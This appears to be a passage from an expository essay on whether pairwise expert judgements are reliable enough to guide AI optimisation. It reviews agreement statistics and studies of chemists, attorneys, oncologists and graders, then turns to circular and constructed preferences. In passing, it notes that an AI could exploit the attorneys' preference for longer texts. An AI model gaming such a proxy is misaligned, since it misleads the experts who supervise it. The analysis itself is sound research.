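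Bobák and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient, also by Kendall and Babington Smith, that equals Fleiss' kappa when chance agreement is one half. It was 0.12, so two participants picked at random agreed on about 56% of comparisons. When the researchers sorted people by the similarity of their answers, they found one group of 93 with an agreement coefficient of 0.34 and another of 41 with 0.37. The remaining 91 participants hardly agreed, and their average consistency coefficient was 0.44, not far above the chance level of 0.3. Sorting people by similarity is bound to raise agreement within the groups, so these figures exaggerate how distinct the groups are. But the low overall agreement seems to reflect both different tastes and random answers.

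### Why a pooled ranking can be reproducible when single answers are not

Despite this low agreement, Bobák and colleagues obtained a clear ranking of the eight positions. After they asked another 104 people about the closest pair, every difference between positions was statistically significant.

This happens because random errors cancel out across many answers. Suppose people prefer one option 60% of the time. Two single answers then agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. But if we take the majority in each of two separate groups of 129 answers, both majorities will favour the preferred option about 98% of the time.

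*Split-half reliability* measures how stable the pooled result is. An analyst splits the data randomly into two halves, fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to each, and correlates the two sets of scores, then repeats this many times and averages the correlations. Each set of scores uses only half the data, so the correlation ρ understates the reliability of the full set. The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which raises a correlation of 0.8 to 0.89.

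In the benchmark by Ai and colleagues, 12 students and researchers compared chatbot answers that differed only in whether an advertisement appeared before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The annotators judged 258 conversations, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label. For overall preference, the corrected split-half reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

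Individual answers are much less predictable than the ranking. The fitted model gives each position a share of preference, and the chance of choosing one position over another, ignoring ties, is its share divided by the sum of the two shares. Without the label, the late position has a share of 0.352 and the position after the answer has 0.281, so people choose the late position only 56% of the time. Even when the gap is widest, between the late position and the one before the answer (0.132), they choose the late position 73% of the time. The ranking is stable because each half of the data contains 129 answers for every pair of positions.

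The high figures need some caution. There are only four positions, and one is clearly unpopular, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The halves contain different conversations but the same 12 annotators, so the result does not show that another dozen people would produce the same ranking. The benchmark also keeps only one answer per comparison, so it does not show how often two annotators would agree on the same pair.

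An AI that learns from a single engineer cannot average answers from many people. Fitting a utility function to her answers does pool them across pairs, but errors have much less chance to cancel in 25 or 75 answers spread over seven attributes than in 129 answers to one question.

### Scale separation reliability and adaptive pairs

Schools and exam boards use pairwise judgements to grade essays, a method they call *comparative judgement*. Researchers in this field usually report *scale separation reliability*, or SSR, which needs no second set of answers. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, define it as

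SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SSR estimates how much of the spread in the fitted Bradley–Terry scores comes from real differences in quality. It equals (SD² − MSE)/SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 0.9, SSR is (4 − 0.81)/4, or about 0.80.

This calculation relies on the model's own estimate of its errors, so researchers have checked it against split halves. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, divided the judges of 26 panels into halves and found that SSR was a good estimate of the correlation between the halves' scores. Evidence that SSR also measures how close the scores are to the truth was mixed. Kinnear and colleagues analysed 101 data sets from several disciplines and accepted SSR as a stand-in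 for agreement between panels, but recommended a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

Researchers agree less on how many comparisons are needed. Kinnear and colleagues consider ten per item generally sufficient. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) uses simulations to recommend 41 per item, which would mean 328 comparisons for 16 designs. The first recommendation aims for a sufficiently reproducible ranking, while the simulations tested when the spread of the scores becomes accurate, which is a stricter requirement. According to the same paper, SSR can also be too high when judges apply different standards.

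SSR can greatly overestimate reliability when a program chooses the pairs. Adaptive programs pair essays that seem similar in quality, because comparing a very good essay with a very poor one reveals little. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 using this method with 23 teachers and examiners and 564 geography essays. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data.

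For example, if all the essays were equally good and the judges tossed coins, some essays would still win more often in the first few rounds. The program would score those essays higher and pair them mostly with each other. It would then make few comparisons between lucky and unlucky essays, which are the ones that could expose the mistake. The spread created by luck would remain in the scores, and the formula would count much of it as real differences in quality.

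Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive procedure reported a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared a subset of the essays in every possible pair, the figure dropped to 0.84, and a separate study with non-adaptive pairs gave 0.72. (These are the published values; the conference paper had 0.82 and 0.70.)

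The programs that steer an AI's search also choose pairs adaptively. Lin and colleagues' rule, for example, favours outcomes that the preference model already rates highly. An analyst who calculated SSR from such answers could get an inflated figure. She could avoid this by setting aside some of the expert's time for randomly chosen pairs and repeats.

### Why none of these measures establishes validity

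All of these measures compare answers with other answers, so an engineer who always picked the tidier flow diagram could get a perfect score on every one. Vitello and Bramley checked validity against the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different one. The scores from the non-adaptive study correlated slightly better with these marks than the adaptive scores did, despite having much lower reported reliability. However, the examiner's marks are also one expert's judgement, so this check depends on whether those marks are valid.

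Consistency is also a poor test of honesty. Kułakowski and colleagues give a numerical example in which six experts rank one option first, but its main rival moves to the top after the organiser adds two experts who lobby for the rival. They propose giving less weight to experts whose ratios are inconsistent, assuming that a dishonest expert under time pressure will contradict herself more than average. But they concede that an expert can be both consistent and dishonest, and quote the decision analyst Ernest Forman's remark that it is possible to be "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". A lobbyist who works out her ratios in advance can make them perfectly consistent.

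Even honest answers can be reproducible and still leave open which objective the AI should have. In the advertising benchmark, people liked an unlabelled advertisement best late in the answer and a labelled one best after the answer. But they said they would be most likely to click on an unlabelled advertisement if it came after the answer. All these rankings have a split-half reliability above 0.95. A developer who wants to serve readers still has to decide whether an unlabelled advertisement is a fair test of what readers want, since some may like it in the text because they don't notice that it is an advertisement. Collecting more answers to the same questions would not settle this.

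## What studies of practising experts have found

Researchers have tested pairwise judgements with practising experts in drug discovery, law, medicine and education. The experts generally agreed with one another more often than chance, though often not by much on a single comparison. It is harder to tell whether they chose well, because few of the researchers had an independent standard to check the choices against.

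### Medicinal chemists choosing between compounds

Medicinal chemists help decide which compounds a drug project should make and test next. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and the drug company Novartis, collected over 5,000 answers from 35 Novartis chemists in several months. They showed the chemists pairs of molecules on a web page and asked them to imagine an early stage of a project and pick the one to follow up. The researchers kept the question vague so that chemists would answer quickly and from instinct. They also left out the data on activity and toxicity that a real project would have.

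Two preliminary rounds tested whether the chemists agreed enough for a model to learn from their answers. In each round, every chemist judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats with the order and the sides shuffled.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 9 | 14 |
| Average kappa within a chemist | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kappa between chemists | 0.40 | 0.32 |

If the answers split evenly between the two options, a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.6 means that a chemist repeated about 80% of her choices. That repeat rate implies that she picked the compound she preferred about 89% of the time. Two different chemists agreed on about 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second.

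Chemists agreed less with each other than with themselves, which suggests that they wanted different things from a compound and not only made occasional slips. If they all had the same preferences and made independent errors, two chemists would agree as often as one chemist agrees with herself. Memory may account for some of the gap, though, because the repeated pairs came in the same round and a chemist who recognised one could give the same answer again.

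The published percentages of repeated choices are higher than the kappas imply, averaging about 90% in the second round. But most of these percentages are impossible with 20 pairs, which allow only multiples of 5%, so the kappas are probably more reliable. Even so, a kappa based on 20 repeats has a margin of error of roughly 0.35 either way, which is too wide to show much about individual chemists. In the second round, one chemist repeated every choice and another had a kappa of 0.16. Among the eight chemists who took part in both rounds, one chemist's kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.69 and another's fell from 0.68 to 0.37.

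After the first round, chemists complained about pairs in which both compounds had serious faults (the researchers call these "plague vs. cholera" pairs). The team then removed compounds with known problem structures, but agreement between chemists fell. This may be a coincidence, since the pairs and some of the chemists had changed. But the filter may have lowered agreement by also removing pairs in which only one compound had an obvious fault, which chemists would most easily agree on.

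In the main run, each pair went to only one chemist, and the researchers treated all the answers as if they came from one person. These 5,000 answers therefore don't measure agreement, but they do show how well a model can predict a choice. The researchers measured this with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives the left compound a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the chemist chose the left than in a random pair where the chemist chose the right. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

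The AUROC rose from 0.6 with 1,000 answers to over 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising at the end. On the pairs from the preliminary rounds, which the model had not seen in training, the AUROC levelled off at about 0.75. The chemists disagreed often enough that, if all pairs are equally hard, even a model that knew the group's preference in every pair would reach only about 0.8.

The researchers did not check the chemists' choices against how the compounds fared in later tests, so the model's ability to predict those choices does not show that it can predict which compounds will succeed. Its scores separated approved drugs from molecules that a program had assembled systematically better than a standard formula for drug-likeness did. However, the drugs were larger than the assembled molecules, which the researchers acknowledge could explain much of the result.

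### Chemists choosing from a list

Chemists agreed less in an earlier study that had them select compounds from lists. For *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) showed 19 chemists about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that can serve as starting points for drugs. The chemists reviewed eight batches of 500 and selected the fragments they would be willing to develop.

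The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 for entirely different selections to 1 for identical ones. When chemists saw fragments again in another batch, their selections had an average similarity of 0.52 to their earlier ones. The average similarity between two chemists' selections was 0.28. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, and they rejected most of these.

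Choung and colleagues believe that their pairwise design produced higher agreement than earlier methods, partly because chemists had less opportunity to anchor on an arbitrary starting value. We can't confirm this by comparing the two sets of figures, because one uses a similarity scale and the other uses kappa, and the chemists judged different molecules for a different purpose.

However, lists should produce less consistent judgements than pairs, because a chemist who selects from a list has to decide how good is good enough. The share of fragments that chemists accepted ranged from 7% to 97%. If two chemists would rank 100 fragments in the same order, they would agree on every pair, but they would disagree about 80 fragments if one accepted the top 10 and the other accepted the top 90.

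Comparisons remove this problem but not differences in taste. In Kutchukian and colleagues' data, one chemist favoured fragments with one or two separate rings and avoided certain structures with three fused rings, while another had the opposite preferences. These two would also have disagreed when comparing pairs of fragments.

### Attorneys judging legal work

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise judgement with scoring by *rubric*, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. The participants were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included drafting counter-arguments to a brief and summarising a credit agreement.

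Two companies supported the study, and each had an employee among the authors. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, supplied the tasks and the rubrics. Snorkel AI, a data company, provided 40 of the attorneys. The other 11 worked at two large law firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes.

Legal work has no answer key, and court results are a poor measure of quality because a strong brief can lose when the facts are bad. The researchers therefore created differences in quality by telling an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write each piece at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, such as precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, an attorney either scored one piece from each level with the rubric or compared the three pieces in pairs.

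| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, a pair counts as correct if the higher-level piece got the higher score, and a tie counts as half correct. The difference of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

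The rank correlations look much further apart than the accuracy rates for single judgements because Yang and colleagues calculated the correlations after pooling the attorneys' judgements on each task. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual rankings fit this explanation. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, while pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%.

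The correlation exaggerates the contrast further. It is 1 for the intended order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for a random order, but with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The figure of 0.908 is for a group of attorneys together, while an AI supervised by one attorney would get answers that match the intended order about two times in three.

Scoring more work would not help the rubrics separate excellent work from good work if they give both the same number of points on average. When two pieces were compared on a single criterion, they got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Perhaps the rubrics missed real differences in quality, but they may also have been a poor match for the differences that the researchers built in. Harvey's lawyers had written the rubrics to grade the tasks, before anyone had decided how the three levels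 would differ.

Agreement between attorneys was low. An attorney's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, but two attorneys picked at random favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. If every attorney independently chose the higher level 66.9% of the time, whatever the task, two of them would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). These figures therefore give no evidence that attorneys shared views about particular tasks, beyond a general tendency to favour the higher level.

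This does not measure how often attorneys agree on the same pair. The model wrote 50 versions of each piece at each level, so attorneys rarely saw the same texts, and only three comparisons had more than one judge. No one judged an unchanged pair twice, so the data also cannot show how often an attorney would repeat her own answer.

### How much of the preference was for length

The excellent pieces were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The higher-level piece was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs, so an attorney could have matched the intended order almost every time by choosing the longer piece. The attorneys scored 66.9%, so they clearly did not do this consistently, but some may have taken length as a sign of quality when the choice was close.

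To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 attorneys to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent piece in each pair stayed the same, but the other piece was replaced with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent piece won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent piece exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

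before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, and Q is the remaining 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 94%.

Preferring the longer memo isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may cover exceptions that the shorter one leaves out. The rewritten rival may also have gained or lost quality along with its extra words. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but it does show that about two-thirds of the measured success of comparisons may depend on length, which an AI could easily exploit.

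The most experienced attorneys followed the intended order least. Those with up to seven years of practice chose the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven people, so the difference may be due to chance. Or senior attorneys may be less impressed by long, elaborate answers, in which case their lower score would reflect better judgement. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model from the developer of the model that wrote the texts, chose the intended winner in 89% of comparisons. This makes it more likely that the levels differed in ways that language models can detect but attorneys don't necessarily value.

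### Oncologists comparing treatment plans

Brachytherapy treats cancer with radioactive sources placed in or near the tumour. A treatment plan has to give the tumour enough radiation while sparing organs such as the bladder and bowel. Pairwise judgements seem most useful for this kind of trade-off.

In *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface*, Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested a program called BRIGHT on the records of ten patients with cervical cancer. BRIGHT generates many treatment plans with different trade-offs between covering the tumour and sparing the organs. A team of three specialists chose one plan per patient and adjusted some of these plans by hand. At least five weeks later, four radiation oncologists separately compared each chosen plan with the one the hospital had used, without knowing which was which. Elekta, which makes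 brachytherapy equipment, partly funded the work.

The four oncologists disagreed on the overall choice in five of the ten cases. They still did better than chance, since four people tossing coins would all agree in only one case in eight. The oncologists then met to discuss the five disputed cases and settled on a single choice for each. Their final choice was BRIGHT's plan in eight cases and the hospital's plan in two.

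The figure of eight out of ten leaves out the earlier disagreement, which may not have mattered much. The oncologists judged that none of the differences in the disputed cases were clinically relevant. They did see relevant differences in four of the five undisputed cases, and preferred BRIGHT's plan in all four. The discussion itself could explain part of this pattern, since people who have just failed to agree may find it easier to say that the choice is unimportant.

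The oncologists did not always choose the plan that scored better on BRIGHT's own measures. The program scores a plan by how far it falls short of, or exceeds, its worst-met coverage target and its worst-met sparing target. BRIGHT's plan was clearly better on these two measures in five cases, but the oncologists disagreed about two of them. In one of these, the patient had a large remaining tumour, and the oncologists eventually preferred the hospital's plan because it gave the tumour a higher dose. BRIGHT had also generated a plan that beat the hospital's on every target, but the team had not found it among the many on offer, so the oncologists did not get to compare it.

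In another case, some oncologists objected that BRIGHT's plan relied on a needle close to the sigmoid, a part of the bowel that moves between treatments. The planned dose looked fine, but the dose the patient received might not have been. An expert who sees the whole plan can notice a risk like this even if the objective leaves it out.

The oncologists also said whether each plan was acceptable on its own. They accepted 37 of 40 BRIGHT plans and 30 of 40 hospital plans, although doctors had used all the hospital plans to treat patients. Dickhoff and colleagues suggest that seeing a better alternative made the oncologists harsher. If so, even a yes-or-no judgement of a single plan depends on what the expert has just compared it with.

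Ten patients and four oncologists are too few to estimate how often specialists disagree in general. The oncologists did not judge any pair twice, so some of the disagreement may be random. They also compared the plans without the patient information the planning team had used, which had affected the team's choice in four cases.

### Ranking retinal images by severity

Experts seem to agree more when the question concerns a single attribute. Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, studied a disease that damages the retinas of premature babies. Six experts sorted 34 retinal images into three categories of severity. Their average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.27. They also compared the images in pairs, choosing the one that showed more severe disease, and the resulting rankings had an average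 correlation of 0.84 between experts.

These two numbers are on different scales, and each ranking draws on many comparisons, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The contrast still makes sense, because two doctors can agree about which eye is worse but disagree about where severe disease begins. Similarly, two chemists who rank fragments the same way can accept different numbers of them. The engineer choosing a plant has a harder task than these doctors, because the attributes she has to weigh conflict.

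### Grading student work

Education has the largest body of evidence on comparative judgement. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37.

If designs need as many comparisons each as student work does, ranking 16 of them with a reliability of 0.70 would take 80 to 112 comparisons, since each comparison involves two designs. A reliability of 0.90 would take 208 to 296. Both ranges exceed the 25 to 75 questions that optimisation researchers usually ask their simulated experts, although a preference model that learns from attributes can need fewer comparisons.

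The assessments typically spread the comparisons over several judges, so they measure the reliability of the group rather than of any one judge. Judges may also agree partly because of surface features such as essay length, which Yang and colleagues mention as a known source of bias.

### Whether experts could state their criteria instead

Comparisons would be unnecessary if experts could describe what they want accurately enough for a program to apply it. The attorneys' rubrics are some evidence that they can't, but other lawyers wrote those rubrics, so they don't show how well an attorney can describe her own standards.

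The chemists who selected fragments reported using about eight properties on average. Kutchukian and colleagues then fitted two kinds of statistical model to each chemist's selections, and could predict the selections from only about two properties. The properties a chemist reported had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted that chemist's selections. One chemist's selections depended mostly on fragment size, which that chemist had not reported using.

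This does not prove that the chemists were wrong about how they made their choices. Many molecular properties are correlated, so size in a model may stand in for another property that the chemist noticed. The researchers tested their method on simulated choices and found that it could detect at least four properties, which makes it less likely that they missed the other six. But the method could still miss a property that decides only a few selections.

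Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested more directly whether stated criteria help an AI imitate an expert. Nine evaluators, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals without comparing them, on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and the reasons for their scores on several examples.

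The researchers then adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to each evaluator by editing its parameters. Given only the evaluator's background, the model predicted between 20% and 39% of the scores exactly. Adding the evaluator's stated criteria lowered the accuracy for seven of the nine evaluators, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The largest fall was 13 percentage points, from about 32% to 18%. When the model was also given the evaluators' reasoning, its accuracy was still lower for seven evaluators than with background alone.

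Lin, Hirota and colleagues suggest that some of the evaluators' knowledge is tacit, or that their questionnaire answers were justifications invented after the fact. The evaluators' standards may also have changed in the meantime. When they scored some proposals again about three months after the first scoring, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though no score changed by more than one point.

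A simpler explanation is that the model could not use the text well. The model was small, and the researchers tried only one editing method. A stronger model that reads the criteria directly might do better. Most of the falls were minor. The tests covered an average of about 49 proposals per evaluator, so one or two predictions would account for a change of 3 points. If the criteria made no difference and each result were independent, a split as uneven as seven falls to one rise would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The study gives some reason to doubt that experts can just write down their standards, but it does not show that comparisons would have worked better, because it did not include any.

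### What the fields have in common and where they differ

Single judgements were unreliable in chemistry, law and brachytherapy, but the three fields cannot be ranked on a common scale. Chemists all saw the same pairs, attorneys saw different versions of the same work, and oncologists could also express a weak preference or none. The chemists' kappa of 0.32 and the attorneys' agreement rate of 55% therefore do not show that chemists are better judges than attorneys.

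Experts found larger differences easier to judge. Before the change in length, the returning attorneys chose excellent over intermediate work 74% of the time, but excellent over good work only 64%. The oncologists disagreed only about plans whose differences they later called clinically irrelevant. If this pattern holds more widely, many of an expert's errors will be on pairs where the wrong choice does little harm. The chemists may be an exception, because nobody asked them how much their choices mattered, and choosing the wrong compound can waste months of work on a project.

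The fields also differ in how disagreements can be handled. Oncologists can meet to discuss a patient, and their discussions produced a single plan for each one. In the chemistry study, only one chemist judged each pair in the main run, so the data used to train the model could not show where chemists disagreed. In law, the researchers could rely on the majority only because many attorneys judged every task.

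Studies of experts provide the least evidence about judgements in which attributes conflict, which matter most for supervising an AI. The higher-level legal texts were meant to be better on all six qualities, so an attorney who recognised the differences had no trade-off to make. Even so, attorneys chose the intended text only two times in three. Yang and colleagues also generated texts that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, but only an AI model judged these. The retinal experts judged only severity. The chemists and oncologists faced conflicting attributes, but only the chemists judged the same pairs twice, and they did so within a single round.

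## Why one person's choices contradict each other when attributes conflict

An expert can contradict herself without making a mistake. Suppose the engineer scores three new designs from 1 to 3 on each attribute, with 3 as the best score:

| Design | Yield | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In each pair, she picks the design that is better on more attributes. A beats B on yield and cost, B beats C on yield and emissions, and C beats A on cost and emissions. Her preferences form a cycle, although she follows a sensible rule and would give the same answers every time. The Bradley–Terry model can only fit them by giving all three designs the same utility. The AI would then treat her as indifferent, even though she has a firm preference in every pair.

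The rule ignores how much better one design is than another, but counting this does not necessarily remove the cycle. Suppose she subtracts the disadvantages from the advantages, and a difference of 2 points counts for less than twice as much as a difference of 1. If each difference counts as its square root, A's net advantage over B is 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. B has the same advantage over C, and C over A, so the cycle remains. If she squares the differences instead, A's net advantage over B is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and the cycle reverses. The three designs tie only if a difference of 2 counts exactly twice as much as a difference of 1.

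Tversky (1969) proved a general version of this result in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. When people compare options on three or more attributes, one attribute at a time, and add up the differences, their preferences are transitive only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. This is equivalent to giving each option a total score and comparing the totals.

People have good reasons to compare options attribute by attribute, since comparing two yields is easier than weighing a yield against an emission, and a dominated option is easy to spot. Tversky expected people to do this more when they see the options side by side, and to judge each option as a whole more often when they see one at a time, but he did not test this. If he was right, the usual two-column table of figures makes the questions easier but also makes cycles more likely.

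### Ignoring small differences

People can also simplify a choice by ignoring small differences. Suppose the engineer considers yield more important than energy cost, but does not trust the simulator when it shows yield differences of two percentage points or less. When the difference is that small, she chooses the design with the lower energy cost. She therefore prefers a 91% design to a 93% design that uses more energy, and the 93% design to a 95% design that uses even more. But she prefers the 95% design to the 91% one, because a four-point difference is too large to ignore.

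The design she ends up with depends on the order in which she sees the three designs. If each new design competes with the current winner, as in the pairwise format that Zintgraf and colleagues tested, whichever design she sees last will win.

Tversky tested whether people use such a rule by offering students five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. From 18 students, he picked eight who seemed likely to produce cycles, and they judged every pair 20 times over five weeks.

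Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices. One student chose each gamble over the next 75% to 85% of the time, where the next gamble always had a smaller prize. But he chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Another said he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. He did not think this would make his preferences circular, but he was not sure.

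In a second experiment, which was closer to what experts do, students chose between college applicants on three attributes: intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He selected 15 of the 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to the differences each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triads were circular. The expected rate was 20% if the students' underlying preferences were transitive and 30% if they followed the threshold rule.

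Tversky chose the people and the options to bring out cycles, so his results do not show how common cycles are. He thought that ignoring small differences could be a good approximation, as long as nobody designs the options to exploit it. A program that searches for better designs in small steps might exploit it by accident, since it would present the engineer with many small losses that she would refuse as a single large one.

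### Priorities that change between answers

Someone's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences were never circular. Suppose the engineer considers only one attribute each time she compares two of the designs in the table, and is equally likely to consider yield, cost or emissions. From best to worst, the designs rank A, B, C on yield, C, A, B on cost, and B, C, A on emissions. Each ranking is transitive, but over many answers she will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

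Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that most evidence for circular preferences may come from variation of this kind. They use a stricter test than looking for majority cycles. If someone always answers from some ranking, even if the ranking changes, then for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

An engineer who switches between attributes is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If she counts attributes and makes no mistakes, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which no mixture of rankings can explain. A person can also exceed the limit without a cycle in their majority choices. For example, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time has no such cycle, but their sum is 1.1, which is above the limit.

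Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight selected students and found a statistically significant violation for only one. They then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two more sets of gambles. One of the 18 violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets.

But a person can pass this test without having transitive preferences. If the engineer counted attributes but made a mistake a third of the time, she would also pick A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The test also needs many repeats of each pair. None of the expert studies described so far asked the same person the same question more than twice, so their data cannot show whether an expert's priorities varied or her preferences were circular.

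### How common circular preferences are

Later studies suggest that a minority of people do have circular preferences between gambles like Tversky's. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data and four replications. A model that allows circular preferences best explained the choices of six of his eight students. For three of the six, there was also strong evidence that their choices did not come from a changing mixture of rankings. In the earlier analyses that the paper summarises, there was such evidence for about a quarter of participants. The share may be lower among people in general, because Tversky's gambles were designed to produce cycles and some of the studies selected their participants.

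For five of the six students with circular preferences, a model that weighs all the differences fitted better than one that ignores small differences. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any threshold-type rule. So telling experts to consider every attribute may not remove their cycles, as the square-root example shows.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate real preference cycles from noise. People usually take longer over close choices and make most of their errors on them, so a cycle of three fast choices is unlikely to be an accident. All the choices were fast in 54% of the majority cycles in one data set and 90% in another. In the most frequent cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs one at a time but rejected them combined.

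The working paper claims to provide conclusive evidence of circular preferences. These percentages alone are not conclusive, because a bored participant may also answer quickly and carelessly. The paper's formal method is stricter, but it still relies on speed as a sign that a choice is easy. The evidence also comes from choices between gambles, so it doesn't show how often an engineer's preferences between plants are circular.

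### How the question changes the answer

Some contradictions appear only when researchers ask for the same preference in two ways. In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher rating. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble.

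One possible reason is that people rely more on the most prominent attribute when they choose, an idea that Ranyard and colleagues trace to later work by Slovic, Tversky and others. The engineer might choose the safer of two plants but rate the more profitable one higher. She could give the same two answers every time, so high test–retest agreement would not reveal the conflict. An AI that learned only from her comparisons would pursue a different objective from one that learned only from her ratings, and neither set of answers shows which objective is right.

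*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on human feedback for language models, reviews this and other ways a question can shape an answer. In a *framing effect*, people choose differently when the same information is worded differently, such as a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate. The plant designs can also be framed in two ways. Going from 91% to 95% raises the yield by about 4%, but it cuts the lost material by almost half, from 9% to 5%. An engineer who reads a table of losses may be more willing to pay for the extra energy than one who reads a table of yields.

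Adding an option can also change the choice between two others. Suppose a third design has a yield of 90% and the same energy cost as the 91% design. Nobody should choose it over the 91% design, but it makes the 91% design look better. Showing only two designs at a time reduces this effect but may not remove it, because the engineer remembers earlier pairs. The oncologists who judged cervical cancer treatment plans may have reacted this way when they rejected a quarter of the hospital's plans after seeing them next to alternatives.

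### Preferences constructed during the question

Slovic argued in 1995 that people often lack a complete ranking of their options, so they construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. This would explain why wording and added options affect choices, and why priorities vary. The engineer puts safety first if she remembers a recent leak, but cost first if she has just read the budget.

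Constructed preferences are more troubling than ordinary noise, which averages out over many answers. If an expert constructs a preference each time she is asked, the average describes how she tends to answer under the conditions in which she was asked. Ghafouri and colleagues think this average can still be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a program can reasonably learn from it, provided that the variation comes from relevant considerations and not from the wording or order of the options.

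Preferences that people construct as they choose need not be arbitrary. The medicinal chemists in Choung and colleagues' preliminary rounds repeated roughly 80% of their choices, which would be surprising if they had made up new priorities for each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other. Choices are likely to be less consistent where attributes conflict, and a study of kidney allocation found that answers were less stable when the trade-offs were harder.

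### Equally good or impossible to compare

The engineer may also be unable to choose between the 95% design and the 91% design. They may be equally good, or they may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers distinguish the two cases with the *small-improvement test*.

1. Take two options between which the person has no preference.
2. Improve one of them slightly, for instance by making the 95% design €1,000 a year cheaper to run.
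3. Check that she prefers the improved version to the original.
4. Ask her to compare the improved version with the other option.

If the original designs were equally good, the cheaper version of the 95% design must be better than the 91% design. If she still has no preference, the original designs were not equally good. The third step rules out the possibility that she has no preference only because the improvement was too small to notice.

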